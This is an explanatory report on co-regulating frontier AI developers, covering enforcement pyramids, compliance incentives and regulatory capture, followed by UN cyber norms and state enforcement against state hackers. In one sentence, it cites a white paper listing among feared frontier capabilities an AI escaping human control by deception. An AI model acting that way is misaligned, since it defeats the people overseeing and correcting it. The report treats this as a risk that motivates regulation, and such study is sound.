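# Co-regulation of frontier AI developers and state enforcement of rules in new technical domains

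## What co-regulation means and why new technical domains are hard to police

In co-regulation, companies help write, check or enforce the rules that bind them, while a public authority sets the aims and has the legal power to intervene. It lies between self-regulation, where companies do all of this without a legal duty to, and direct regulation, where the state does it. American securities dealers have worked under a version of it for decades. More recently, lawmakers and researchers have debated whether it suits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

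The case for co-regulation in a new technical domain is that private operators and the state have different strengths. The operators know how the technology works, own the systems and can change them in weeks, while a legislature may need years to pass a statute. But only the state can fine a company, shut it down or bind a rival that never agreed to the rules. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe the result as two competing deficits. Governments have a technical deficit because they struggle to turn legal commands into engineering requirements quickly enough. Handing the job to industry standard-setters creates a democratic deficit, because many of the choices concern values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and voters cannot hold a company to account for them. Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer.

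The same mismatch appears in inspections. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, compared public and private inspectors in several American and Australian industries. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body with powers under federal law, inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the federal regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff could expect. These figures are old and cover only a few cases, but the problem Braithwaite drew from them remains. Companies may be more able than the government to police themselves, but less willing. Left alone, they stop the violations that cost them money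 and tend to ignore the rest.

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate, so software poses an enforcement problem that drug plants do not. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective regimes mostly control physical things. Inspectors can count centrifuges or advanced chips, for example.

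### Frontier developers and the dangers governments fear

The term "frontier AI" entered regulatory debate largely as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined it, to mean highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The white paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation at scale, mounting catastrophic cyber attacks, and escaping human control by deception. Its contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not think the models then on the market had capabilities that dangerous.

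Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would fit frontier AI badly. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even to the developer. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread, through open release and other routes, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. They called self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough. They asked for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a way to secure compliance, which could be a supervisory authority with power to punish or a licence to develop and deploy models.

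Companies meanwhile wrote their own rules in frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, but they differ in where they set their thresholds and how often they test. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces their influence on binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The term "co-regulation" starts to matter here because private rules were shaping public law.

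### Four ways to divide the work

Two decades earlier, the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defined co-regulation as a mechanism in which an EU law set the objectives and left recognised parties in the field, such as companies, trade associations or non-governmental organisations, to meet them. Those parties could agree on the practical arrangements. The Commission then had to check their draft agreement against EU law, and the underlying act could give Parliament and the Council two months to propose changes or object. The act also had to set out what would happen if a party broke the agreement or the agreement failed.

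That last requirement is the legal backstop, the power of a public authority to impose its own rules or penalties when the industry's arrangement breaks down. This mattered to members of the European Parliament. In the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement*, the committee recommended that Parliament refuse any co-regulation law without explicit provisions for verification and for a "call-back mechanism". Self-regulation, by contrast, meant guidelines that the parties adopted among themselves and for themselves, with no implied endorsement from the EU.

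The agreement ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Someone who thinks frontier AI involves such choices could cite the agreement against co-regulating the industry at all. Verbruggen judged in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* that the ambition to encourage private regulation had remained a "paper reality".

Braithwaite's variant, enforced self-regulation, works firm by firm, whereas the EU's definition works by sector. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups and other interested parties, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for an internal compliance group to enforce them, and state inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group's independence and toughness. If management overrules the group, the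 compliance director must report it to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's own rules also becomes an offence.

Braithwaite used accounting as his example. Legislatures required "true and fair" accounts, a standard so vague that any company could find an expert to approve its books. Once a company had written down its own specific method and had it ratified, it could no longer defend its accounts by arguing that opinions differ. He also expected company-specific rules to change faster than general ones, because an agency could let one firm try a new safety test without setting a precedent for every other firm.

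| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who acts on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies | Companies | Companies, if anyone |
| Co-regulation | Companies and other parties, within aims set by law | Mostly the parties, with public verification | The parties, with the state as legal backstop |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company, subject to state approval | The company's compliance group, under state audit | The company by discipline, the state by prosecution |
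| Direct state regulation | The state | State inspectors | The state |

The term "co-regulator" is looser than any of these because it can refer to three different jobs a company might do. A *rule-writer* helps draft the rules that a public authority will adopt or enforce, as AI developers did with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A *rule-keeper* runs its own rules under threat of state punishment, as in Braithwaite's scheme. A *delegate* has power from the state to inspect, discipline or exclude other companies. The securities dealers' association held that kind of power, and its successor, FINRA, holds it now.

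People who argue about whether AI companies should be co-regulators often have different jobs in mind. A company that writes the rules can tilt them toward its own methods, one that polices itself may be tempted to ignore its own breaches, and one to which the state delegates authority gains power over its competitors. Delegation also needs a statute behind it, because an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind the others, a point *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes in discussing a slower pace of development.

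### The enforcement pyramid

All of these arrangements except pure self-regulation rely on a threat. The standard account of how such a threat should work is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which arranges a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, an inspector who finds a breach tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then moves up to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation of the licence. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so persuasion should resolve most cases.

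The regulator escalates enforcement when a firm resists and eases it when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite take this rule from game theory, where it is called tit-for-tat. A regulator that always punishes loses the goodwill of firms that meant to comply, while firms that did not mean to comply exploit a regulator that always persuades.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. At its base, the state lets the industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses the privilege, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed commands with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to commands with automatic punishment. In this model, self-regulation and state regulation complement each other, because the prospect of the upper layers gives an industry its reason to make the lowest one work.

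The sanctions at the top of the pyramid must be credible because a firm may gain by delay. If the penalty for complying next year is the same as for complying today, the firm's lawyers should negotiate for a year, even when compliance would be cheap. Escalation removes that gain, but only if the firm believes the agency can and will escalate. A severe power alone does not create that belief. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a broadcasting regulator whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air. No politician would accept that except after an extraordinary offence, so the station can ignore the threat when its offences are ordinary. An AI regulator that could only order a model with millions of users off the market would be in much the same position. The remedy is to add intermediate sanctions to the pyramid, so that the regulator has a sanction the public would accept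 for each offence.

The evidence for the theory was suggestive at the time. Among 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had found a cluster of "benign big guns", which held enormous powers (the central bank could take over banks, drug regulators could keep a product off the market) but almost never used them. This fits the claim that strong powers allow regulators to rely on persuasion, but it would also fit agencies that were simply neglecting enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's page *responsive regulation*, on his own website, lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence.

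### When a firm complies

The pyramid rests on a calculation that fits in one line. A firm complies when

**p × F + L ≥ C**

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the penalty, *L* is whatever else the firm expects to lose by violating (reputation, customers, access to a market) and *C* is the cost of complying. Suppose a developer would lose $60 million by holding back a model for tests that the law requires. The fine is $100 million and the chance of detection 30 percent, so the expected fine is $30 million, and the firm will test only if it expects to lose at least another $30 million in other ways. Raise the chance of detection to 60 percent and the fine is enough on its own. (The numbers are invented.)

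Braithwaite cites a formal result by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard gets stricter, the cost of complying (*C*) rises steeply while the expected penalty (*p × F*) barely changes, so more firms choose not to comply. Past some point, a stricter rule protects the public less. That point differs from firm to firm, which was part of Braithwaite's case for letting rules differ too.

In practice *F* is often smaller than the statute suggests. Regulators publish guidance, and many state or imply that a firm that followed it need only fix the problem for the future. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a governance system can reduce risk but never remove it, which makes a stringent penalty for an isolated failure hard to justify. Together, these points reduce the firm's duty to something like due diligence.

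The condition also leaves out a lot. It treats the firm as a single decision-maker, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who take the inspector aside and ask him to insist on a repair that head office has refused to pay for. It assumes that firms know the law and accept it. The OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, lists failure to understand the law, loss of belief in it and unfair procedure as causes of non-compliance alongside weak deterrence. The condition also omits timing. Many of the studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) indicate that companies change their behaviour in anticipation of regulation, when *p* and *F* are still zero.

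Compliance is also a matter of degree. The same review warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork but carries on as before. The temptation to do this grows with *C*, which for a frontier developer may include pausing its main product. Jonas Schuett has argued that this cost gives developers a strong incentive to comply superficially. A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out harm to everyone else, so a firm can weigh its own costs correctly and still run a risk of damage that no fine could repair. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted sanctions that take away the ability to offend, such as the loss of a licence, for actors whom deterrence will not stop.

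### The information gap and regulatory capture

New technology lowers *p* more than the other three terms, because *p* depends on what the regulator can see. A frontier developer can use a model inside the company without releasing it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. An official may need to know how much computing power went into a training run to show that a law covers a company, yet may have no right to demand the figure until the law is shown to apply. New York addresses this by requiring large developers to register with the state, but California's law has no such requirement.

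Access to the model would close only part of the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven kinds of advantage that AI companies have over outsiders seeking evidence about a system, including data, usage records, and the engineering tools needed to study it. The rest of the gap comes from people's reluctance to share what they know. One drug company executive told Braithwaite that his staff had instructions to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing.

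So the regulator needs the company's help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "trust but verify", meaning that government should draw on what developers know about their technology while making sure that others can check their claims. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that inspectors who behave like police learn little. Friendly relations bring in information, but they are also how regulatory capture begins.

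Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a more ordinary route, in which policymakers know they lack expertise, so they ask the people who have it, and those people work for the dominant companies. Fast innovation, a wide information gap and concentrated resources all make an industry more prone to capture, and frontier AI has all three.

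The remedy for this is disputed. The *Framework* treats capture as one reason not to set up a central AI regulator. Not having one would avoid a captured agency, but the companies would keep their advantage in knowledge. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that cooperation leads to capture, but thought some forms of capture harmless or even useful. They proposed to contain the rest through "tripartism", which gives citizens' associations a role in regulation alongside the agency and the firm. In a coal mine, the third party could be a trade union, whose members work underground and can see whether the roof is propped. Outside groups monitoring a frontier developer can't observe its work in this way unless someone gives them access.

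## Voluntary norms between states in cyberspace

An enforcement pyramid needs a regulator, and states have none above them. When one government hacks another's power grid, nobody can fine it or take away its licence. Diplomats at the United Nations have therefore spent two decades writing norms, which are shared expectations of proper conduct that a state accepts without a legal duty to obey. Vermeer found that consensus on norms was a key theme in the governance of all four technologies he studied. In cyberspace, states reached that consensus with almost no means of enforcing it.

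### How the UN made its rules

Russia first brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998. Starting in 2004, the Assembly convened six successive Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of 15 to 25 officials that could issue a report only if every member agreed. Two of the six did not reach agreement. The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 a group of 20 experts, including members from the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them.

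The next round collapsed in June 2017 because the experts could not agree about international law. Western members wanted the report to confirm that the rules on self-defence, countermeasures and the conduct of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba's representative objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and give powerful states a pretext for using force unilaterally. Michele Markoff, the American expert, replied that governments that would not affirm those rules seemed to believe they could act online without limits.

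The Assembly then ran two processes at once. The United States sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an Open-ended Working Group that any member state could join. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures* gives the 2020 votes as 153 to 11 for the American text and 104 to 50 for the Russian one, which means that many states backed both. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. The working group's report extended agreement on the eleven norms from a panel of experts to the whole UN membership, and the expert group explained each norm.

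A second working group followed, and its members spent much of their time arguing about what should come after it. interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* describes rival plans for a permanent body, one led by France with EU backing and another from Russia and its partners. The two sides settled on a compromise on 11 July 2025. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) recounts that the group adopted its final report by consensus that day, after four years of work. The General Assembly set up the new body, the Global Mechanism, that December.

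According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it holds a plenary and meetings of two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping states build capacity. It holds a review conference in the fifth year. Decisions need consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. The Mechanism's first chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

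The first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026, reopened the dispute over whether rules should be binding. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* explains that Russia and several other states want binding rules, while most Western governments, led by the United States, want to keep them voluntary. Delegates also disagreed about who should appoint the people running the thematic groups, which López scheduled to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. In October the dispute moved to the General Assembly's First Committee. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Russia tabled a draft resolution there favouring a binding treaty built on national sovereignty. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control from outside a body it could not control from inside, while Russia called its wording neutral.

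### What the norms require

Three of the eleven norms are restraints. A state should not damage another state's critical infrastructure, should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents or use its own teams for attacks. The other eight call for action. States should cooperate on security, weigh all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident, help one another against criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help from a state under attack, keep supply chains secure, and report software flaws responsibly.

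The infrastructure norm is narrower than its short version suggests. It covers states that conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The reference to international law ties the norm to the questions on which the 2017 group could not agree. The word "intentionally" could excuse damage that spreads by accident. The norm also may not cover a state that breaks into a power company's network and waits, since it has not yet damaged anything. Each state decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical, although the 2021 experts listed energy, water, transport, finance and elections among the examples.

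In their 2021 explanation of the norm on territory, the experts wrote that a government should take all reasonable and feasible steps to deal with a wrongful operation coming from its territory once it learns of the operation or receives notice of it in good faith. They did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. Notice from a victim is not in itself an accusation that the government is responsible.

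CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article from March 2026, argues that this duty is already binding law but that nobody has ever applied it. Its example is the fraud compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 while local authorities ignored or protected the compounds. The example is strong because the locations are public, so the governments can hardly claim not to know about them. The legal claim is weaker, because the UN experts kept the duty on the list of voluntary norms and the United Kingdom argued in 2021 that state practice was not yet enough to establish a binding rule for cyberspace.

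### How norms form

In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the international lawyer Duncan Hollis criticised governments for concentrating on the content of cyber norms and giving too little attention to how norms come to work. They defined a norm as a collective expectation about the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity. Under this definition, a norm needs four things: a group to which it applies, an act that it requires or forbids, a ground for calling the act right or wrong (law, politics, religion or professional standards), and a shared belief among the group's members that the others expect this of them.

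Committees can write the first three parts of a norm, but the fourth, a shared expectation, has to develop over time, and a signed text is only weak evidence that it has. On this view, the UN reports supplied an identity, the "responsible state", and a list of acts. The people who plan operations inside intelligence services may not share the expectation, and they were not the ones negotiating in New York.

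Norms can grow out of habit, when people come to see a common practice as an obligation. They can also come from what Finnemore and Hollis called norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that set out to change expectations. Norm entrepreneurs can promote a norm in three ways. They can use incentives, as the United States did when it threatened sanctions before its 2015 agreement with China on commercial espionage. They can persuade others that the norm is right. They can also bring others into a group whose members conform because they want to belong.

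The choice of forum also matters, because attaching a new norm to an established body of rules gives the norm authority but draws it into existing disputes over those rules. This is roughly what happened when the UN experts tied the norms to international law. Parties may accept the same rule for different reasons. Western governments could see the eleven norms as a supplement to existing law, while Russia could see them as a step towards a treaty. That ambiguity made consensus possible in 2015 but has kept the two sides arguing since.

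Finnemore and Hollis argued that a norm can survive a violation, depending on how other states react and whether the violator claims a right to do what it did. A government that signs insincerely may later find the commitment awkward to disown. Their theory is more realistic than a simple test of obedience but harder to refute, because a supporter can interpret almost any reaction short of open approval as evidence that the norm survives.

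### The infrastructure norm against the record

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to follow that year's norms. The same day, hackers cut the power in western Ukraine. They had used malware called BlackEnergy to get into several substations. TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage* reports that about 230,000 people lost electricity for a couple of hours. Security researchers blamed Sandworm, a group that Western governments say is part of Russian military intelligence. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russia had had an expert on the panel that wrote the norms. Russia and Ukraine were already in armed conflict, so the law of war also applied, but that law gives no general permission to switch off civilians' electricity.

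The NotPetya attack began in June 2017, within a week of the failed expert group's last meeting. The attackers hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. In Ukraine it hit banks, power companies and hospitals, then spread abroad to firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018, the United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military, and Moscow denied responsibility. The damage inside Ukraine fits the norm's wording well, but the word "intentionally" leaves room to argue that the norm does not cover the damage elsewhere.

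Another gap is that a norm against damage does not cover preparing to cause it. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The targets had little value for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. China denied involvement. No outage followed, so the operation falls outside the norm. The United States also has an interest in this gap. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American operators had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid, a report President Trump called untrue.

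Such intrusions have continued. In August 2026, American authorities disrupted a campaign that had run for years through hijacked internet-connected devices, according to court records described in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The campaign's targets included power companies and the Department of Energy.

The clearest recent breach of the norm took place in Poland, where on 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national emergency response team, judged the aim "purely destructive", according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026). At the wind and solar sites the attackers corrupted control equipment and cut communication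 with the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant they had been stealing data since March. When they tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software blocked the program, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). Nobody lost heat or power, but the attack destroyed equipment, and intentional damage is enough to breach the norm.

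The same attack shows why blame takes time. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET, a security company, named Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, attributed the attack with medium confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). Britain and the EU did not formally blame Centre 16 until July 2026, SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports. The analysts agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which agency carried out the attack. That disagreement matters less for a norm addressed to states than for sanctions against named officers.

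Poland also had a duty under the norms to protect its infrastructure. The attackers got in through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and didn't require multi-factor authentication. The norm applies to the government, but the operators of the sites control how users log in to these devices.

That same July, a small British power plant went offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that the hackers were probably Iranian, and notes a coordinated attack on more than 30 American water utilities around the same time. The British energy minister confirmed a cyber incident at a small generator. If the suspicion is right, the case resembles the 2015 attack in Ukraine on a smaller scale. However, claims from unnamed sources are a poor basis for counting it as a state's breach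 of the norms.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

These cases prove that states break the norm, but not how often, because people remember the attacks that happened. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied the question more systematically in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014). They listed pairs of states with a history of hostility, searched public sources for cyber incidents between them, and coded each incident for type and severity. Only 20 of the 126 active rivalries had any incidents, and most of those were minor. They concluded that rivals were holding back.

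If so, the restraint came before the norm. The period they studied ended four years before the UN experts agreed on anything about infrastructure, so fear of retaliation, lack of skill or plain lack of interest must explain it. A later version of the dataset runs to 2020 and contains more than 400 incidents. That growth does not show that the norm failed, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear:

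**reported attacks = opportunities × share taken × share exposed**

Reported attacks can increase even as states break a norm less often. In a hypothetical year, states have 100 chances to attack a foreign grid and take 10 of them. Investigators expose half, so the public hears of 5 attacks. Ten years later, with more systems online and more states able to attack them, states have 400 chances a year and take 20, and better investigators expose every attack. Reported attacks have quadrupled, but the rate at which states break the norm has halved, from 10 to 5 percent. In practice, no one outside government can observe the number of opportunities, and the share of attacks that investigators expose is largely a guess.

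The share of state operations that is exposed also differs between countries. A tracker of publicly known operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes 77 percent of suspected operations since 2005 to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Western companies and governments produce most of the reports behind such lists, and they have more reason to look for Russian malware in Poland than for American malware in Russia. The UN's survey of how states carry out the norms is no better a check, because it is voluntary and governments fill it in themselves.

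How accused states defend themselves is another kind of evidence. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. By that reasoning, a state's denial that it attacked infrastructure, when it could have claimed a right to do so, is some evidence of a norm against such attacks. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript, contains a small example from July 2026, in which Russia and Ukraine both argued as if such attacks were wrong. After Italy raised attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure, Russia's delegate complained that Italy had ignored Ukrainian attacks on Russia's. Ukraine answered that public attribution and sanctions exist to register a joint protest.

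But denial is easy, and states have other reasons for it. NotPetya's attackers may have disguised it as ransomware out of respect for a norm, but they may equally have wanted only to avoid retaliation. Stronger evidence of respect for the norm would be a government giving up an attack that it wanted to carry out and could have carried out safely. Records of such decisions, if they exist, are secret. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that the norm gives victims an agreed standard to cite but has not stopped at least one major power from repeatedly attacking electricity supplies.

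### Giving companies a seat

Private operators own much of the infrastructure the norms are meant to protect, and they often detect an attack before any government does. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hacking. States did not adopt the idea, and companies then made their own pledges.

Thirty-four technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April 2018. Apple, Google and Amazon were not among the original signatories. The signatories promised to protect all their customers wherever they were, to refuse to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses, to give users better tools for defending themselves, and to work together. More than a hundred other companies joined later.

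French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018 with the support of more than 50 states, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook, and many universities and civil society groups. Some of its nine principles overlap with the UN norms, such as protecting infrastructure, while others are new, such as preventing private companies from hacking back at attackers. By late 2021, about 80 states and 700 companies supported it. The United States joined that year, but Russia and China, the governments Western states most often accuse of cyberattacks, never joined.

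In Finnemore and Hollis's terms, the companies were acting as norm entrepreneurs and creating a new identity, the responsible technology company, with its own duties. Scholars have mostly studied this ambition. *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018), by Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato, examines how Microsoft came to promote norms, not whether signatories changed their conduct. Such change is hard to establish because neither text gives an outside body the power to inspect signatories or expel those that break their commitments. The Tech Accord's main promise is especially difficult to check, because a company that helped with a secret operation would normally have to keep quiet about it. Russia also challenges the promise. According to Kommersant, its delegate told the July session that the largest developers present themselves as neutral while working as contractors for their countries'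 armed forces and intelligence services.

Companies have had less success at the UN itself. The Mechanism's rules allow outside organisations to take part, but any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) reported in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Those blocked included cybersecurity companies, universities and think tanks. European states rejected some Russian applicants in turn. The chair's talks with the objecting states changed nothing. EU Cyber Direct expects the thematic groups to hear from outside experts more readily than the plenary does, but only the plenary can agree on a text.

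## How states enforce rules against cyber attackers

While diplomats argue over norms, police, prosecutors and finance ministries enforce national law against attackers. They can publicly name attackers, charge them, freeze their money, request their extradition, or seize the servers they use. Most of these measures work only if the attacker, or something the attacker values, is within a government's reach, and many attackers live outside it.

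### Naming the attacker

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and, often, announcing it. Investigators seldom have conclusive proof. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the security company FireEye of 72 hacking groups it linked to China, explains how analysts build a case from an operation's tools, its targets, the money and staff it must have needed, and slips such as language settings or working hours. Attackers can fake some of these clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted code resembling North Korea's, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. FireEye thought that people who plant false clues often make mistakes that expose them.

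Security companies supply much of the evidence against cyber attackers, because victims call them in after a break-in and their software runs on customers' machines. In February 2013 Mandiant, which later became part of FireEye, published a report tracing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, but the head of the US Senate's intelligence committee called the findings "essentially correct". American officials had talked about Chinese spying for years but could rarely show their evidence without revealing how they got it, whereas Mandiant could publish its own. FireEye believed the publicity gave the US government the political support it needed to confront China.

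Attackers suffer little from being named. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven operations that others had attributed to states. Attribution was comparatively strong in all of them, but there were almost no legal consequences or compensation. Nayak and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate a scoring model for autonomous weapons, so the sample is not representative, and they did not test whether naming deters anyone. Attribution is useful in practice because a government must identify an attacker before it can charge or sanction them.

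### Charges and sanctions

To indict cyber attackers, prosecutors must identify the individuals involved, not just the country responsible, and be willing to disclose evidence in court. On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. The officers, none of whom has stood trial, were the first foreign government personnel the department had charged over commercial cyber espionage.

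Such charges mainly restrict where a suspect can travel. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada whom prosecutors accused of organising the theft of American military aircraft designs. He pleaded guilty in an American court in March 2016. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an employee of an aircraft-engine maker. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

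A government can impose sanctions with less evidence than a prosecution needs, and without arresting anyone. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people behind serious cyber attacks. Americans may not do business with anyone sanctioned under it. An intelligence officer with no money in the West and no plans to go there loses little. A ransomware gang, which locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, has more to lose because its income comes from companies that must obey the sanctions. After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, the gang's business suffered, but its hackers continued their attacks and kept switching to other ransomware so that victims would not know whom they were paying.

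Governments have since also targeted the gangs' suppliers. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, lists sanctions in 2025 against three firms that rented servers to criminals: Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Government spies use the same kind of hosting, so a measure against one supplier can inconvenience both criminals and spies.

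Sanctions and criminal charges have not stopped Sandworm, the Russian military group behind NotPetya. The United States sanctioned Russian military intelligence in March 2018 and charged six of its officers in October 2020, more than three years after NotPetya. In 2022, security researchers caught the group attacking Ukraine's power grid again.

### Extradition and the two cybercrime conventions

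The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention is the main treaty on cybercrime. It was adopted in November 2001, entered into force in July 2004 (Digital Watch, *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*), and had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). Each party must outlaw specified acts, such as breaking into computers and damaging data, and be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly when another party asks. These crimes automatically count as extraditable under any extradition treaty the parties already have. A party that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors.

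Extradition works when the suspect is in a country that cooperates. Israel, a party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, arrested Rostislav Panev, a suspected developer of the LockBit ransomware, in August 2024 and extradited him to the United States in March 2025. Russia and China have not joined the convention, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

Russia campaigned instead for a UN treaty, and the General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It comes into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reported that it had 95 signatories but only three ratifications by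 early November 2026, so it doesn't yet bind any state.

The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that each attached conditions. All three rejected the clause that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice, and Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. Russia, China, Britain and the EU have signed, and the Dutch database lists Canada and India as 2026 signatories. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty.

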